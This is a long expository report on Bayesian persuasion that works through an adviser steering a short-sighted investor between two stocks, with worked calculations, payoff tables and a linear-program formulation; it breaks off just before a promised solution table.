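# Bayesian persuasion with a myopic receiver: how a forward-looking sender can use partial disclosure to steer a choice

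## The sender, the receiver and the rule of disclosure

Bayesian persuasion is a problem in game theory about influence through information. One party, the sender, can observe facts that bear on a decision, while another, the receiver, makes the decision without seeing them. Before observing anything, the sender chooses a rule for how much she will pass on and tells the receiver what it is. This rule is her only means of influence, since she cannot pay him or overrule him, and she cannot depart from it once she has announced it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the problem its name and its general form. They showed that the sender can often gain even when the receiver is fully rational and knows that she designed the rule to suit herself.

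If the sender and receiver wanted the same thing, the sender would reveal everything, as Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*. Here they disagree about time, since the sender cares about the long run and the receiver about the immediate payoff. In the stock example, from Dughmi and Xu (2016) in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, a financial adviser wants her client to buy whichever share will do best over the years, while the client looks only at short-term returns.

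### The parts of the model

We can define the terms with a simpler example than the stock market. Suppose a weather forecaster at a seaside resort also rents out umbrellas, and a visitor must decide each morning whether to rent one.

The state θ is anything the receiver does not know that affects the payoffs. Here it is the day's weather, wet or dry. Both parties know the prior μ₀(θ), the probability of each state before any message arrives. In this example, 20 per cent of days are wet. The receiver, a visitor, chooses an action a, which is whether to hire an umbrella. The receiver's payoff is r(θ, a) and the sender's is s(θ, a). The visitor gets −1 if he hires, whatever the weather. If he does not hire, he gets −2 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one. He therefore does best to hire when the probability of rain is above one half. The sender, a forecaster, gets 1 if the visitor hires and 0 if he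 does not, whatever the weather.

What remains is the signalling scheme, the rule of disclosure itself. It gives, for every state θ and every possible signal σ, the probability φ(σ | θ) that the sender sends that signal in that state. A scheme with a different signal for each state discloses everything, and a scheme with the same signal in every state discloses nothing. Between the two lie all the schemes that mix the states up to some degree, often with the help of chance. The forecaster might announce that she will say "rain" on 90 per cent of wet days and also on 15 per cent of dry ones. (Usage varies between authors. Kamenica and Gentzkow use "signal" for the whole rule, and others write "experiment" or "information structure".)

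Play goes in this order:

1. The sender announces a signalling scheme and binds herself to it.
2. The state comes about, with the probabilities in the prior.
3. The sender sends a signal, with the probabilities that the scheme lays down for that state.
4. The receiver, who knows the scheme and sees the signal but not the state, revises his beliefs.
5. He takes the action with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs, and both parties collect their payoffs.

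The sender need not know the state at step 3, so long as her signal depends on it in the announced way. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who does not know what is wrong with a patient but can choose a diagnostic test of a given accuracy, which serves as her scheme. The mathematics is the same whether an adviser knows the facts and has committed to a disclosure rule, or does not know them and picks a public test.

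### From signal to belief

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. The posterior, the receiver's probability for state θ after he has seen signal σ, is

μ(θ | σ) = μ₀(θ) φ(σ | θ) ÷ Σ μ₀(θ′) φ(σ | θ′),

where the sum runs over all the states θ′. The top line is the chance that θ occurs and produces the signal. The bottom line is the chance of the signal from any state at all.

Of 100 days at the resort, 20 are wet and 80 are dry. The forecaster says "rain" on 18 of the wet days and 12 of the dry ones. The visitor therefore hears "rain" on 30 days, of which 18 are wet, so his posterior is 18/30, or 60 per cent, and he hires. On the other 70 days he hears "dry". Only two of these are wet, so his posterior drops to about 3 per cent. Weighted by how often each forecast comes, the two posteriors average to the 20 per cent he started with.

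Suppose the forecaster now announces a looser rule, under which she says "rain" on 90 per cent of wet days and 60 per cent of dry ones. The visitor hears "rain" on 66 days, still only 18 of them wet, so his posterior probability of rain when he hears it is 27 per cent, and he leaves his umbrella behind. Only the rule has changed, not the word or the weather. Even if the forecaster announced that she would say "dry" on every wet day and "rain" on every dry one, a visitor who had read the announcement would know the weather exactly.

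This is what Dughmi and Xu mean when they describe a signal as an abstract object with no meaning beyond the posterior it produces. It is also why the receiver has to know the scheme. Bayes' rule depends on φ, so a visitor who hears "rain" without knowing how freely the forecaster uses the word cannot work out a posterior.

### Commitment, and two neighbouring problems

Everything above depends on the sender choosing a disclosure rule at step 1 and following it at step 3. If the forecaster could instead look at the sky before deciding what to say, she would say "rain" on dry days too, because she earns her fee in any weather. The visitor would expect this and ignore her.

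In that situation, which game theorists call cheap talk, messages don't directly affect payoffs and the sender has promised nothing. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the forecaster's situation, in which the sender always wants the same one of two actions, as a case where no informative equilibrium exists. When the sender's and receiver's interests partly overlap, messages can carry some information. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding paper on the subject, showed that under standard assumptions the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Mistrust forces this vagueness on both sides, whereas in Bayesian persuasion the sender chooses how vague to be and the receiver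 can rely on her choice.

Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, says that a sender can lie in cheap talk but not in persuasion. A persuader can still say something false. A forecaster who says "rain" on 15 per cent of dry days does so on those days, but she has published the rate and the visitor has already allowed for it. She cannot raise the rate to 60 per cent while letting him believe it is still 15.

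Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that commitment is a strong assumption. They also prove that the sender gains at least as much under it as in any other communication game with the same payoffs, so the model gives an upper bound on her gain from communication even when commitment is doubtful. The proof does not establish whether law, contract or reputation can hold a real adviser to her disclosure rule.

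The forecaster could also fill her order book by cutting the price. A discount would change the visitor's payoffs, whereas a forecast changes only his beliefs about them. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule payments out. Economists call the design of rules and payments, with people's information held fixed, mechanism design. Bayesian persuasion is the one-receiver case of information design, which holds the rules fixed and chooses what people know. Real principals often do both. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, cites Uber, which varies its drivers' pay and how much they can see of a trip before accepting it. He shows that a sender who can use both tools and deals repeatedly with the same receiver always has an optimal contract in which she pays nothing until she has committed to revealing the state from then on.

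### Two meanings of "myopic"

Dughmi and Xu's investor makes one decision. He is myopic because his payoff function r measures short-term returns, while the adviser's function s measures long-term ones. He reasons without error, and the model needs nothing extra to represent him. The same two functions could represent any other difference in their preferences.

In work on repeated advice, "myopic" describes how the receiver chooses. Gan and colleagues define a myopic agent as one who takes the action with the highest immediate reward at each step. A far-sighted agent maximises his total reward over time and takes into account what the sender will tell him later. A receiver can have long-term payoffs without having any later rounds to consider, as when someone chooses a pension fund once for retirement thirty years away.

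The second meaning matters a great deal because the sender can influence a far-sighted receiver by promising him better information tomorrow if he does as she likes today. She must also consider that he may act today with tomorrow's information in mind. In *Dynamic Information Design*, Farhadi and Teneketzis (2020) describe how a disclosure planned for next month already affects choices this month. With a myopic receiver that link disappears, and the sender need only consider what he believes now.

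The assumption of a myopic receiver can fit people who think ahead. A visitor who stays at the resort for a single day can learn from the record of past forecasts, but he decides only once, so he has no future choices to protect. Farhadi and Teneketzis note that a sequence of such short-lived receivers is equivalent to one myopic receiver. Gan and colleagues have in mind the users of a ride-sharing app or a shopping site. In *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014) study an adviser and an investor over many rounds, and add the case of a large number of investors. One client among thousands cannot expect his own purchase to change what the adviser publishes next week, so he has no reason to give up anything today to influence it. The assumption fits worst where a single large client deals with the same adviser for years.

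### When the receiver is indifferent

The usual assumption is that a receiver who is indifferent between two actions takes the one the sender prefers. Suppose the forecaster says "rain" on every wet day and on a quarter of dry ones. The visitor then hears "rain" on 40 days in 100, 20 of them wet, so his posterior is exactly one half. This leaves him indifferent between hiring and not hiring, and under the assumption he hires. Kamenica and Gentzkow adopted this convention, Dughmi and Xu followed, and *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) still describes it as standard.

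The reason is partly technical. Without the convention, the forecaster would want to say "rain" on as close as possible to a quarter of dry days without reaching it, so no scheme would be best. The convention usually makes little practical difference. If she is unsure of the visitor's goodwill, she can say "rain" on 19 of the 80 dry days instead of 20. His posterior then rises to 20/39, a little over 51 per cent, so he strictly prefers to hire, and she loses one hire in a hundred days. Renault and colleagues defend the assumption in the same way, arguing that an adviser facing a reluctant investor would release a little more information to persuade him to invest.

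Persuasion can fail badly, though, when it depends on the receiver breaking a tie in the sender's favour. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) describes a job candidate who is as likely to be qualified as not. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short contract or offer a long one, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to her. Suppose that the long contract is never better for him than the short one, and ties with it only when he is certain that she is qualified. If he breaks the tie in her favour, full disclosure earns her 0.5 on average. If he prefers the short contract even slightly, no scheme can earn her more than 0.1, because no belief makes the long contract strictly his best choice.

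Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that, with finitely many states and actions, the sender's payoff does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties if every action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best one at some belief. Almost all finite problems meet this condition. The umbrella problem meets it because hiring an umbrella is the only best choice when the receiver's belief is above one half, and going without is the only best choice when it is below.

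### Where the model came from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion predates the name and goes back to a series of reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote for the United States disarmament agency between 1966 and 1968, published as a book in 1995. According to Forges, they were concerned that a country that acts on secret information also reveals it. They studied an infinitely repeated game in which only the long-run average payoff counts. Early moves therefore have no direct effect on the payoff and can serve purely as signals, which the informed player can use to give his opponent any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior. Persuasion theory uses this result but only part of the setting. Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state when he moves and has made no binding promise. Kamenica and Gentzkow remarked that the solution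 concept in those games implicitly allows for commitment, but Forges disputes this reading.

In *Influence through ignorance*, Brocas and Carrillo (2007) study a sender who has no private information. She decides only whether to keep gathering evidence that everyone will see or to stop, like a committee chairman who can prolong a discussion or call the vote. They call the influence she gains by stopping at the right moment "rents of public ignorance". This influence shrinks, and can vanish, when other sources of information compete with hers.

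Their model had two states and three actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow generalised it in 2011 to arbitrary preferences, priors and sets of actions. Dughmi and Xu then asked how hard it is to compute the best scheme when there are many actions. They introduced the adviser and her short-sighted client as a less artificial example than Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom case.

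## The stock adviser: full disclosure, no disclosure and a partial rule

In Dughmi and Xu's example, the adviser's client will buy one of two stocks. Each stock is of low, moderate or high type, named after its short-term return. The three types are equally likely, and the two stocks' types are independent.

| Type | Probability | Short-term return (investor's payoff) | Long-term return (adviser's payoff) |
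|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/3 | 1 + ε | 1 |
| High | 1/3 | 2 | 0 |

Here ε is a small positive number. In numerical examples, we take ε = 0.09, so a moderate stock returns 1.09 in the short term. Dughmi and Xu suggest that the high type has a poor long-term return because a very high short-term return may be a sign of volatility or overvaluation. They add that the adviser may look further ahead to protect her reputation.

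Only moderate stocks pay anything in the long term, and they pay 1, so the adviser's expected payoff is the probability that her client ends up with a moderate stock.

A state is a pair of types, one for stock A and one for stock B. Each of the nine states has probability 1/9. The last column of this table gives the partial rule used below.

| Stock A | Stock B | A fully informed investor buys | The adviser wants him to buy | Partial rule |
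|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Either | Either | Toss a coin |
| Low | Moderate | B | B | Recommend B |
| Low | High | B | Either | Toss a coin |
| Moderate | Low | A | A | Recommend A |
| Moderate | Moderate | Either | Either | Toss a coin |
| Moderate | High | B | A | Recommend A |
| High | Low | A | Either | Toss a coin |
| High | Moderate | A | B | Recommend B |
| High | High | Either | Either | Toss a coin |

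The adviser and the investor want different purchases in only two of the nine states, those with one moderate and one high stock.

### Telling him everything, and telling him nothing

If the adviser reveals both types, the investor buys a high stock whenever there is one, which is in five states. He buys a moderate stock in three states, and in the remaining state both stocks are low. The adviser's expected payoff is therefore 3/9, or 1/3. The investor's is

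5/9 × 2 + 3/9 × (1 + ε) + 1/9 × 0 = 13/9 + ε/3,

or about 1.47 when ε is 0.09.

If she reveals nothing, the two stocks look the same to him. Whichever he buys is moderate with probability 1/3, so the adviser again gets 1/3. His own expected return is the average of the three types, (0 + 1 + ε + 2)/3 = 1 + ε/3, or 1.03.

The adviser does equally badly under full disclosure and no disclosure, but for different reasons. Four of the nine states contain exactly one moderate stock. In those states, an uninformed investor picks the moderate stock half the time, by chance. A fully informed investor always picks it when the other stock is low and never when the other stock is high, which also comes to half. The adviser would like the investor to know enough to avoid picking a low stock over a moderate one, but not enough to pick a high stock over a moderate one.

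### The partial rule

Dughmi and Xu's solution is a recommendation scheme, a signalling scheme in which each signal is advice to take a particular action. Here the investor hears only "buy A" or "buy B". When exactly one stock is moderate, the adviser recommends it. Otherwise, she tosses a fair coin to decide which stock to recommend.

He will follow the advice only if it is good for him in the short term. Dughmi and Xu leave the reader to check this with a simple use of Bayes' rule. The easiest way is to count over 18 months in which each state occurs twice.

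| State (A, B) | Months in 18 | Months in which she says "buy A" |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, low | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate, high | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate, moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Low, low | 2 | 1 |
| Low, high | 2 | 1 |
| High, low | 2 | 1 |
| High, high | 2 | 1 |
| Low, moderate | 2 | 0 |
| High, moderate | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 9 |

The investor hears "buy A" in nine of the months. Stock A is moderate in five of them, low in two and high in two. Stock B is low in four, high in four and moderate in only one, when both stocks are moderate and the coin picked A. Dividing these counts by nine gives his posteriors after hearing "buy A".

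| Type | Stock A (recommended) | Stock B (not recommended) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Moderate | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| High | 2/9 | 4/9 |

From these we get the expected short-term return of each stock:

- Stock A: 5/9 × (1 + ε) + 2/9 × 2 = 1 + 5ε/9
- Stock B: 1/9 × (1 + ε) + 4/9 × 2 = 1 + ε/9

Stock A's expected return is higher by 4ε/9, so he buys it. He likewise buys B when she says "buy B", since the rule treats the two stocks alike. The rule therefore meets the obedience constraint, which requires that no other action have a higher expected payoff for the receiver, given the recommendation. With ε at 0.09, the recommended stock has an expected return of 1.05, against 1.01 for the other.

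The adviser recommends each stock half the time, so the two columns of the table must average to the prior, 1/3, in every row, and they do. Two columns are enough because the rule is symmetric. Dughmi and Xu prove that when all the options have the same odds, at least one best rule is symmetric, meaning that every recommendation is equally likely and all the options the sender doesn't recommend share one posterior.

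### Why no rule does better

The adviser's payoff under the partial rule is 5/9, because five of the nine states contain a moderate stock and the investor buys one in all five. The other four states contain no moderate stock, so no disclosure rule can give her a higher payoff. If she told everything to an investor who cared only about long-term returns, that investor would also buy a moderate stock in exactly those five states, so her conflict with the actual investor does not lower her payoff.

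Persuasion rarely works this well. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, and the judge wants to convict only the guilty, who make up 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation produces a conviction 60 per cent of the time, whereas a judge who shared his aim would convict every time.

The judge is also exactly indifferent when she convicts, whereas the investor strictly prefers to follow the advice. If the judge strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could loosen his investigation slightly and win more convictions. The adviser can't gain from the investor's margin of 4ε/9 in this way, because the investor already buys a moderate stock whenever there is one. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, except in some knife-edge cases, a receiver who still considers every state possible after a signal from the sender's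 best scheme must be indifferent between two actions. Their result does not cover the investor, because "buy A" rules out the two states in which only B is moderate.

### Why the investor follows the advice

The adviser could get the same result without recommending anything, by labelling each stock "moderate" or "not moderate". A stock labelled "not moderate" is equally likely to be low or high, so its expected short-term return is 1, while a stock labelled "moderate" returns 1 + ε. If the labels differ, the investor buys the moderate stock. If they match, he and the adviser are both indifferent between the two stocks.

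In his survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, Dughmi gives the same explanation for a version of the example with job candidates: the receiver prefers the middle type to an equal mix of the bottom and top types. In the stock example, the mix has an average return of 1, and the moderate return is slightly higher. An investor who could tell high stocks from low ones would choose the high ones. When he can't, a stock that might be high is equally likely to be worthless, so he prefers the moderate one.

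Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general argument for replacing the labels with recommendations. The two labels can appear in four combinations, but the investor has only two actions. The adviser can therefore replace every combination that leads him to buy A with the words "buy A", and do the same for B. Since A was a best choice in each case she merged, it remains a best choice when he knows only that one of those cases has occurred. The argument works for any scheme, so a sender need only consider recommendations. It also explains the margin. With labels, the moderate stock is ahead by ε in the four states where the labels differ and neither stock is ahead in the other five, so the average lead is 4ε/9.

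The adviser must keep low and high stocks pooled, so that the investor cannot tell them apart. Suppose she says "buy A" and he then learns from a newspaper that B is high. B is high in four of the nine "buy A" months in the 18-month count. In those four months, A is moderate twice, low once and high once, so its expected return is 1 + ε/2. B is certain to return 2, so he buys B. If he always finds out when the other stock is high, he abandons the advice in four cases out of nine and follows it in the rest. The adviser's payoff then falls from 5/9 to 1/3, the same as under full disclosure.

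### Pooling the best with the worst

Rules like this one, which puts the best and worst stocks in one category and the middling ones in another, turn up in other persuasion problems. In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2023) study problems in which the receiver picks an action on a scale and the sender always wants a higher one. They ask when a sender who pools two extreme states, and separately pools two moderate ones, will get a higher action from the extremes. One of their examples is Goldstein and Leitner's model of bank stress tests, in which the regulator groups the weakest banks it wants investors to fund with the strongest banks, and these banks receive the most funding. The strong banks make the weak ones more attractive to investors. Pooling has the opposite effect in the stock example, where the low stocks make the high ones unattractive.

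*Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a school's grading policy. Students' marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A top employer hires students whose expected mark is at least 80, and a lesser one hires those whose expected mark is at least 40 but below 80. The school earns 1 for each student hired by the top employer, 0.9 for each hired by the other and nothing for an unemployed graduate. Its best policy is to give an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5, and a B to the rest. The students above 77.5 average 88.75, so the school can also give an A to its weakest students and the A group will still average exactly 80. Moving the weakest students out of the B group raises that group's average to exactly 40, so every student gets a job.

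Chen and colleagues do not expect any school to adopt this policy. They argue that such rules are hard to audit or explain, and they study what a sender loses by using only labels that each cover one unbroken range. When the state is a single continuous quantity and the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate of it, the best rule of this kind gives her at least half the payoff of the best unrestricted rule. If the quantity is spread evenly over its range, as the marks are, the guarantee rises to two thirds.

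Their guarantee does not cover a choice between two stocks, but we can apply the same restriction to the adviser by requiring her labels to group neighbouring types. If she marks stocks "high" or "not high", the investor buys a high stock whenever he can, and her payoff is only 2/9. If she marks them "low" or "not low", then in eight of the nine states he buys a stock that is not low, and half the time that stock is moderate. This rule in effect warns him off bad stocks, and it earns her 4/9, four fifths of the best possible payoff. His expected return is 4/3 + 4ε/9, or 1.37, much higher than under the partial rule.

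### When the moderate stock pays less

Dughmi and Xu set the moderate type's short-term return just above 1. The variations below use their odds but were calculated for this report. In them, the moderate return, m, can lie anywhere between 0 and 2.

Under the partial rule, the recommended stock has an expected return of (5m + 4)/9 and the other stock (m + 8)/9. The difference is 4(m − 1)/9, so the investor follows the advice only if m is at least 1. The same condition applies with the labels, where a moderate stock has to return at least the average of a low one and a high one.

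Below that point the rule backfires. If m is 0.8, the recommended stock has an expected return of 0.89 and the other 0.98, so the investor buys the stock the adviser did not recommend. That stock is moderate in only one of the nine states, so the adviser does a third as well as she would by disclosing nothing.

She can repair the rule by changing what she does when one stock is low and the other high. Neither stock is worth anything to her in these two states, so she is indifferent between them, but the investor is not. Suppose she recommends the high stock in these states with probability p. Each kind of unequal pair has probability 2/9, and in each we can compare the recommended stock with the other.

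| Pair | Average lead of the recommended stock |
|---|---|
| Moderate and low | m |
| Moderate and high | m − 2 |
| Low and high | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |

When the stocks are of the same type, the lead is zero. Adding up the three rows and multiplying by 2/9 gives an overall lead of (4m + 8p − 8)/9. The investor follows the advice when this is not negative, that is, when

p ≥ 1 − m/2.

For m = 0.8, when one stock is high and the other low, she must recommend the high one at least 60 per cent of the time. She still recommends a moderate stock whenever there is one, so she still gets 5/9. Her good advice when neither stock is moderate doesn't lower her payoff, and it makes up for the money the investor loses when she recommends a moderate stock over a high one.

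At the minimum value of p, the investor's expected return is (m + 2)/3, the same as he would get with no information. Like the judge, he gains nothing from the advice and has no reason to disobey it.

The repair works for m as low as 0, where the adviser must recommend the high stock over the low one every time. If moderate stocks lost money in the short term, she would have to give up some moderate stocks even then. Other changes to the example can also upset the balance. For instance, if high stocks were more common than low ones, the pool of the two would average more than 1.

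Raising m brings the investor's preferences closer to the adviser's. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that closer preferences never lower the sender's payoff but can either increase or reduce how much she discloses. As m rises from 0 to 1, the adviser's best payoff stays at 5/9, while the least informative rule she can use to choose between low and high stocks changes from always favouring the high one to tossing a coin. Once m passes 2, the investor also likes moderate stocks best, so the adviser can tell him everything.

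### Ranking high above low

The adviser can also set p to 1 even when she doesn't need to. She then ranks the types in the order moderate, high, low and recommends the better-ranked stock, tossing a coin only if both are of the same type. This ranking follows her own preference and uses his only where she has none.

With the original return of 1 + ε, the recommended stock is now moderate with probability 5/9, high with probability 3/9 and low with probability 1/9. The other stock is moderate with probability 1/9, high with probability 3/9 and low with probability 5/9. The investor's expected return rises to (11 + 5ε)/9, or 1.27, and the adviser still gets 5/9. Dughmi and Xu's rule is therefore not the only best rule for the adviser, and the investor would much prefer this one.

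The adviser also has a selfish reason to choose the ranking. Under the coin-tossing rule, the investor obeys because the recommended company leads by 0.04. A small error in his estimate of the moderate return, or a slight dislike of that company, could change his mind. Under the ranking, the lead is 4(1 + ε)/9, or 0.48, about twelve times as large.

The adviser must give her ranking as a recommendation rather than label each stock separately. If labels distinguished high stocks from low ones, the investor could pick out the high stock when the other was moderate. When she says "Buy A", he cannot tell whether A is a moderate stock she ranked above a high one or a high stock she ranked above a low one.

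### Who gains and who loses

We can now compare the main rules, again with ε = 0.09 in the last column.

| Rule | Adviser | Investor | Investor, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 1/3 | 1 + ε/3 | 1.03 |
| Full disclosure | 1/3 | 13/9 + ε/3 | 1.47 |
| Warn of low stocks only | 4/9 | 12/9 + 4ε/9 | 1.37 |
| Recommend moderate, otherwise toss a coin | 5/9 | 1 + 5ε/9 | 1.05 |
| Rank moderate, high, low | 5/9 | 11/9 + 5ε/9 | 1.27 |

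Full disclosure, the warning and the ranking differ only in the two states with one moderate and one high stock. In these states, the investor always buys the high stock under full disclosure, half the time under the warning and never under the ranking. Each time he buys the moderate stock instead, the adviser gains 1 and the investor loses 1 − ε. No rule can remove this conflict. Under the coin-tossing rule, the investor also loses 2/9 on average, with no gain to the adviser, because he sometimes buys a low stock when he could have bought a high one.

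No rule in the table leaves the investor worse off than he would be with no information. This holds for Bayesian persuasion in general, since a receiver who reasons correctly can always ignore the signal. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves that it also holds for a receiver who underreacts, moving his beliefs only a fixed part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. The receiver's gain can still be very small. The coin-tossing rule improves on no disclosure by 2ε/9, or 0.02, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge gains nothing. Without an investigation she acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation she is right about all of the 40 per cent of defendants she acquits and half of the 60 per cent she convicts, which again makes 70 per cent.

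So whether the investor has lost out depends on the alternative. If he would otherwise have guessed, the adviser has helped him slightly. If he could have had the full facts, he loses 0.42 under the coin-tossing rule and 0.20 under the ranking.

This counts only his short-term returns. The partial rule also raises his long-term returns from 1/3 to 5/9, so he may be glad of it later if he is going to live on those too. He may even want the rule in advance if he knows he will be tempted by a high stock when he sees one.

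Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022), in *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, model this kind of temptation using harmful consumption such as smoking. Their consumer gives too much weight to the present, so every day he plans to quit tomorrow. He doesn't know how high his own risk is. If he learned it exactly, he might find it high enough to regret smoking but too low to make him stop. Before making any choices, he would therefore prefer a rule that sends the same warning to everyone whose risk is above some cutoff. The warning groups people with fairly high risks with those at the highest risk, and the average risk in the group is high enough to make them all abstain. A consumer without the bias towards the present would do best with full information.

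This gives a reason to withhold information for the receiver's benefit, but using such a rule doesn't prove that the sender has good intentions. Mariotti and colleagues find that a lobbyist who wants people to consume as much as possible would also use a single warning with a cutoff, but would set the cutoff at a different level of risk. They note that a policymaker who overlooked people's self-control problems could mistake the lobbyist's warning for a public health measure.

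### More than two stocks

With two stocks, full disclosure is no worse for the adviser than silence. As the list grows, full disclosure becomes much worse, because the investor is more likely to find a high stock. Dughmi illustrates this with a professor who has several students on the job market. The professor is up for tenure soon and wants a company to hire a short-term achiever, while the company would rather have a long-term achiever. The payoffs are the same as in the stock example, but now the sender is the impatient one. As the number of students grows, the professor's payoff tends to 0 under full disclosure and to 1 under the partial rule.

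For n stocks, the probability that none is moderate is (2/3)ⁿ, so the adviser gets 1 − (2/3)ⁿ from either the coin-tossing rule or the ranking. Under full disclosure, the investor buys a moderate stock only if at least one stock is moderate and none is high. The probability of this is (2/3)ⁿ − (1/3)ⁿ. The next table lists the values from these formulas and the investor's returns for ε = 0.09.

| Number of stocks | Adviser, full disclosure | Adviser, ranking | Investor, full disclosure | Investor, ranking |
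|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.88 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

The investor still follows the advice in every row, because the recommended stock has an expected return above 1.03, the average over all stocks, so the others must have expected returns below 1.03. But the advice costs him more and more compared with full disclosure. Ten stocks nearly always include both a moderate one and a high one, so the adviser and the investor nearly always prefer different stocks.

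One person may not be able to follow every company on a long list. If a different analyst covers each stock, the analysts can still apply the labels "moderate" and "not moderate" without consulting each other, and the adviser's firm loses nothing. More generally, Dughmi and Xu show that when the options have identical, independent odds and no payoff is negative, a scheme that signals about each option separately can always earn the sender at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best scheme would.

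Their general method does not always find the best separate labels. It flags each of n options with probability 1/n. With two stocks, it flags every moderate stock and, in the simplest version, a quarter of the low and high ones. At least one stock is flagged three quarters of the time, and a flagged stock is moderate with probability 2/3, so the adviser gets 1/2. She gets 5/9 with the plain labels because they never give a low or high stock the same label as a moderate one.

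## Finding the best recommendations with a linear program

When the two stocks had equal odds, the adviser could get the investor to buy a moderate stock whenever there was one, so her best rule was easy to find. Usually the investor's own interests prevent this, and she has to decide in which states to recommend the stock he prefers, and how often. She can find the answer by solving a linear program, which is the problem of choosing a set of numbers to make one weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within fixed limits. Standard software can solve very large linear programs.

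### Why recommendations are enough

A program needs a fixed list of signals, whereas a sender could invent as many as she likes. As we saw with the stock labels, she can merge signals that lead to the same action, so one recommendation for each action is enough. The algebra is short. Suppose that a scheme has two signals, σ and σ′, and that the investor buys stock A after either. Because he prefers A to B after σ,

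Σ μ₀(θ) φ(σ | θ) [r(θ, A) − r(θ, B)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the states, and the same holds for σ′. Now let the adviser replace both signals with the words "buy A". In each state she says this with probability φ(σ | θ) + φ(σ′ | θ), so the inequality for "buy A" is the sum of the two old ones, and the investor still prefers A. He buys the same stock in every state as before, and neither party's payoff changes.

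Merging destroys information, since the investor can no longer tell σ from σ′. If he also had to choose how much to buy, he might want to know which of the two it was. He would then have more actions, and the adviser would need a recommendation for each.

Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this result to the revelation principle, a theorem that lets the designer of an auction or a tax consider only schemes in which people report the truth. But the revelation principle takes people's information as given, while here the sender designs it.

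The argument assumes that the sender can predict what the receiver will do after each signal. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a sender who has some data about the prior but does not know it. The receiver's response to a signal depends on the prior, so the sender cannot be sure which signals lead to the same action. In an example with three states and two actions, the best pair of recommendations guarantees the sender a payoff of 1/4, but a scheme with more messages guarantees more.

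The argument also fails if the receiver will accept any action that is nearly the best. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, study a sender who plans for the receiver to choose whichever of these actions is worst for her. Even with only two actions, A and B, she may need three signals: one after which only A is good enough, one after which only B is, and one after which both are. They give an example in which a sender who only recommends actions gets at most half of what she could get with other signals. The number of possible signals grows exponentially with the number of actions, because any group of actions might be the acceptable ones.

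### The program line by line

The receiver's actions are numbered from 1 to n. The unknowns are the probabilities φ(i | θ) that the sender recommends action i in state θ. Dughmi and Xu write the sender's problem as follows.

Maximise Σ_θ Σ_i μ₀(θ) φ(i | θ) s(θ, i), subject to

1. Σ_i φ(i | θ) = 1, for every state θ;
2. φ(i | θ) ≥ 0, for every state θ and action i;
3. Σ_θ μ₀(θ) φ(i | θ) [r(θ, i) − r(θ, j)] ≥ 0, for every pair of actions i and j.

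The sum to maximise is the sender's expected payoff if the receiver always follows her advice. Each term is the probability that state θ occurs and she recommends i, multiplied by her payoff in that case. Lines 1 and 2 require that the unknowns be probabilities and that she recommend exactly one action in each state.

Line 3 contains the obedience constraints, which require that following recommendation i be at least as good for the receiver as taking any other action j. The receiver compares the actions using his posterior, which has the total probability of the signal in its denominator. That probability depends on the unknowns, so dividing by it would make the constraint non-linear. But it is the same for every state and never negative, so we can multiply both sides by it without changing which is larger. If the sender never recommends i, both sides are zero and the constraint holds.

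In the stock example, long-term returns appear in the sum to maximise and short-term returns in line 3.

### A case where obedience binds

With two stocks of three types, the program has nine states, 18 unknowns and two obedience constraints. We keep the types and the long-term returns but set the short-term returns to exactly 0, 1 and 2. A stock is now low with probability 0.1, and moderate or high with probability 0.45 each. Dughmi and Xu do not treat this case, and all the figures for it are new calculations.

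The adviser would like the investor to buy a moderate stock whenever there is one, which would give her a payoff of 1 − 0.55² = 0.6975. To do this, she would have to recommend a moderate stock over a high one every time. But the recommended stock would then return 1.2825 on average and the other 1.4175, so the investor would buy the other. That stock is moderate only when both are, so the adviser's payoff would be 0.2025, less than half of what she gets by saying nothing.

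To see how far she can go, write ML for the state in which A is moderate and B is low, and so on. The obedience constraint for "buy A" is

0.045 [φ(A | ML) − φ(A | LM)] + 0.09 [φ(A | HL) − φ(A | LH)] + 0.2025 [φ(A | HM) − φ(A | MH)] ≥ 0.

States in which both stocks are of the same type drop out of the constraint, because the investor is indifferent between them. The constraint for "buy B" is equivalent, since the stocks have the same odds. The solution is in this table.

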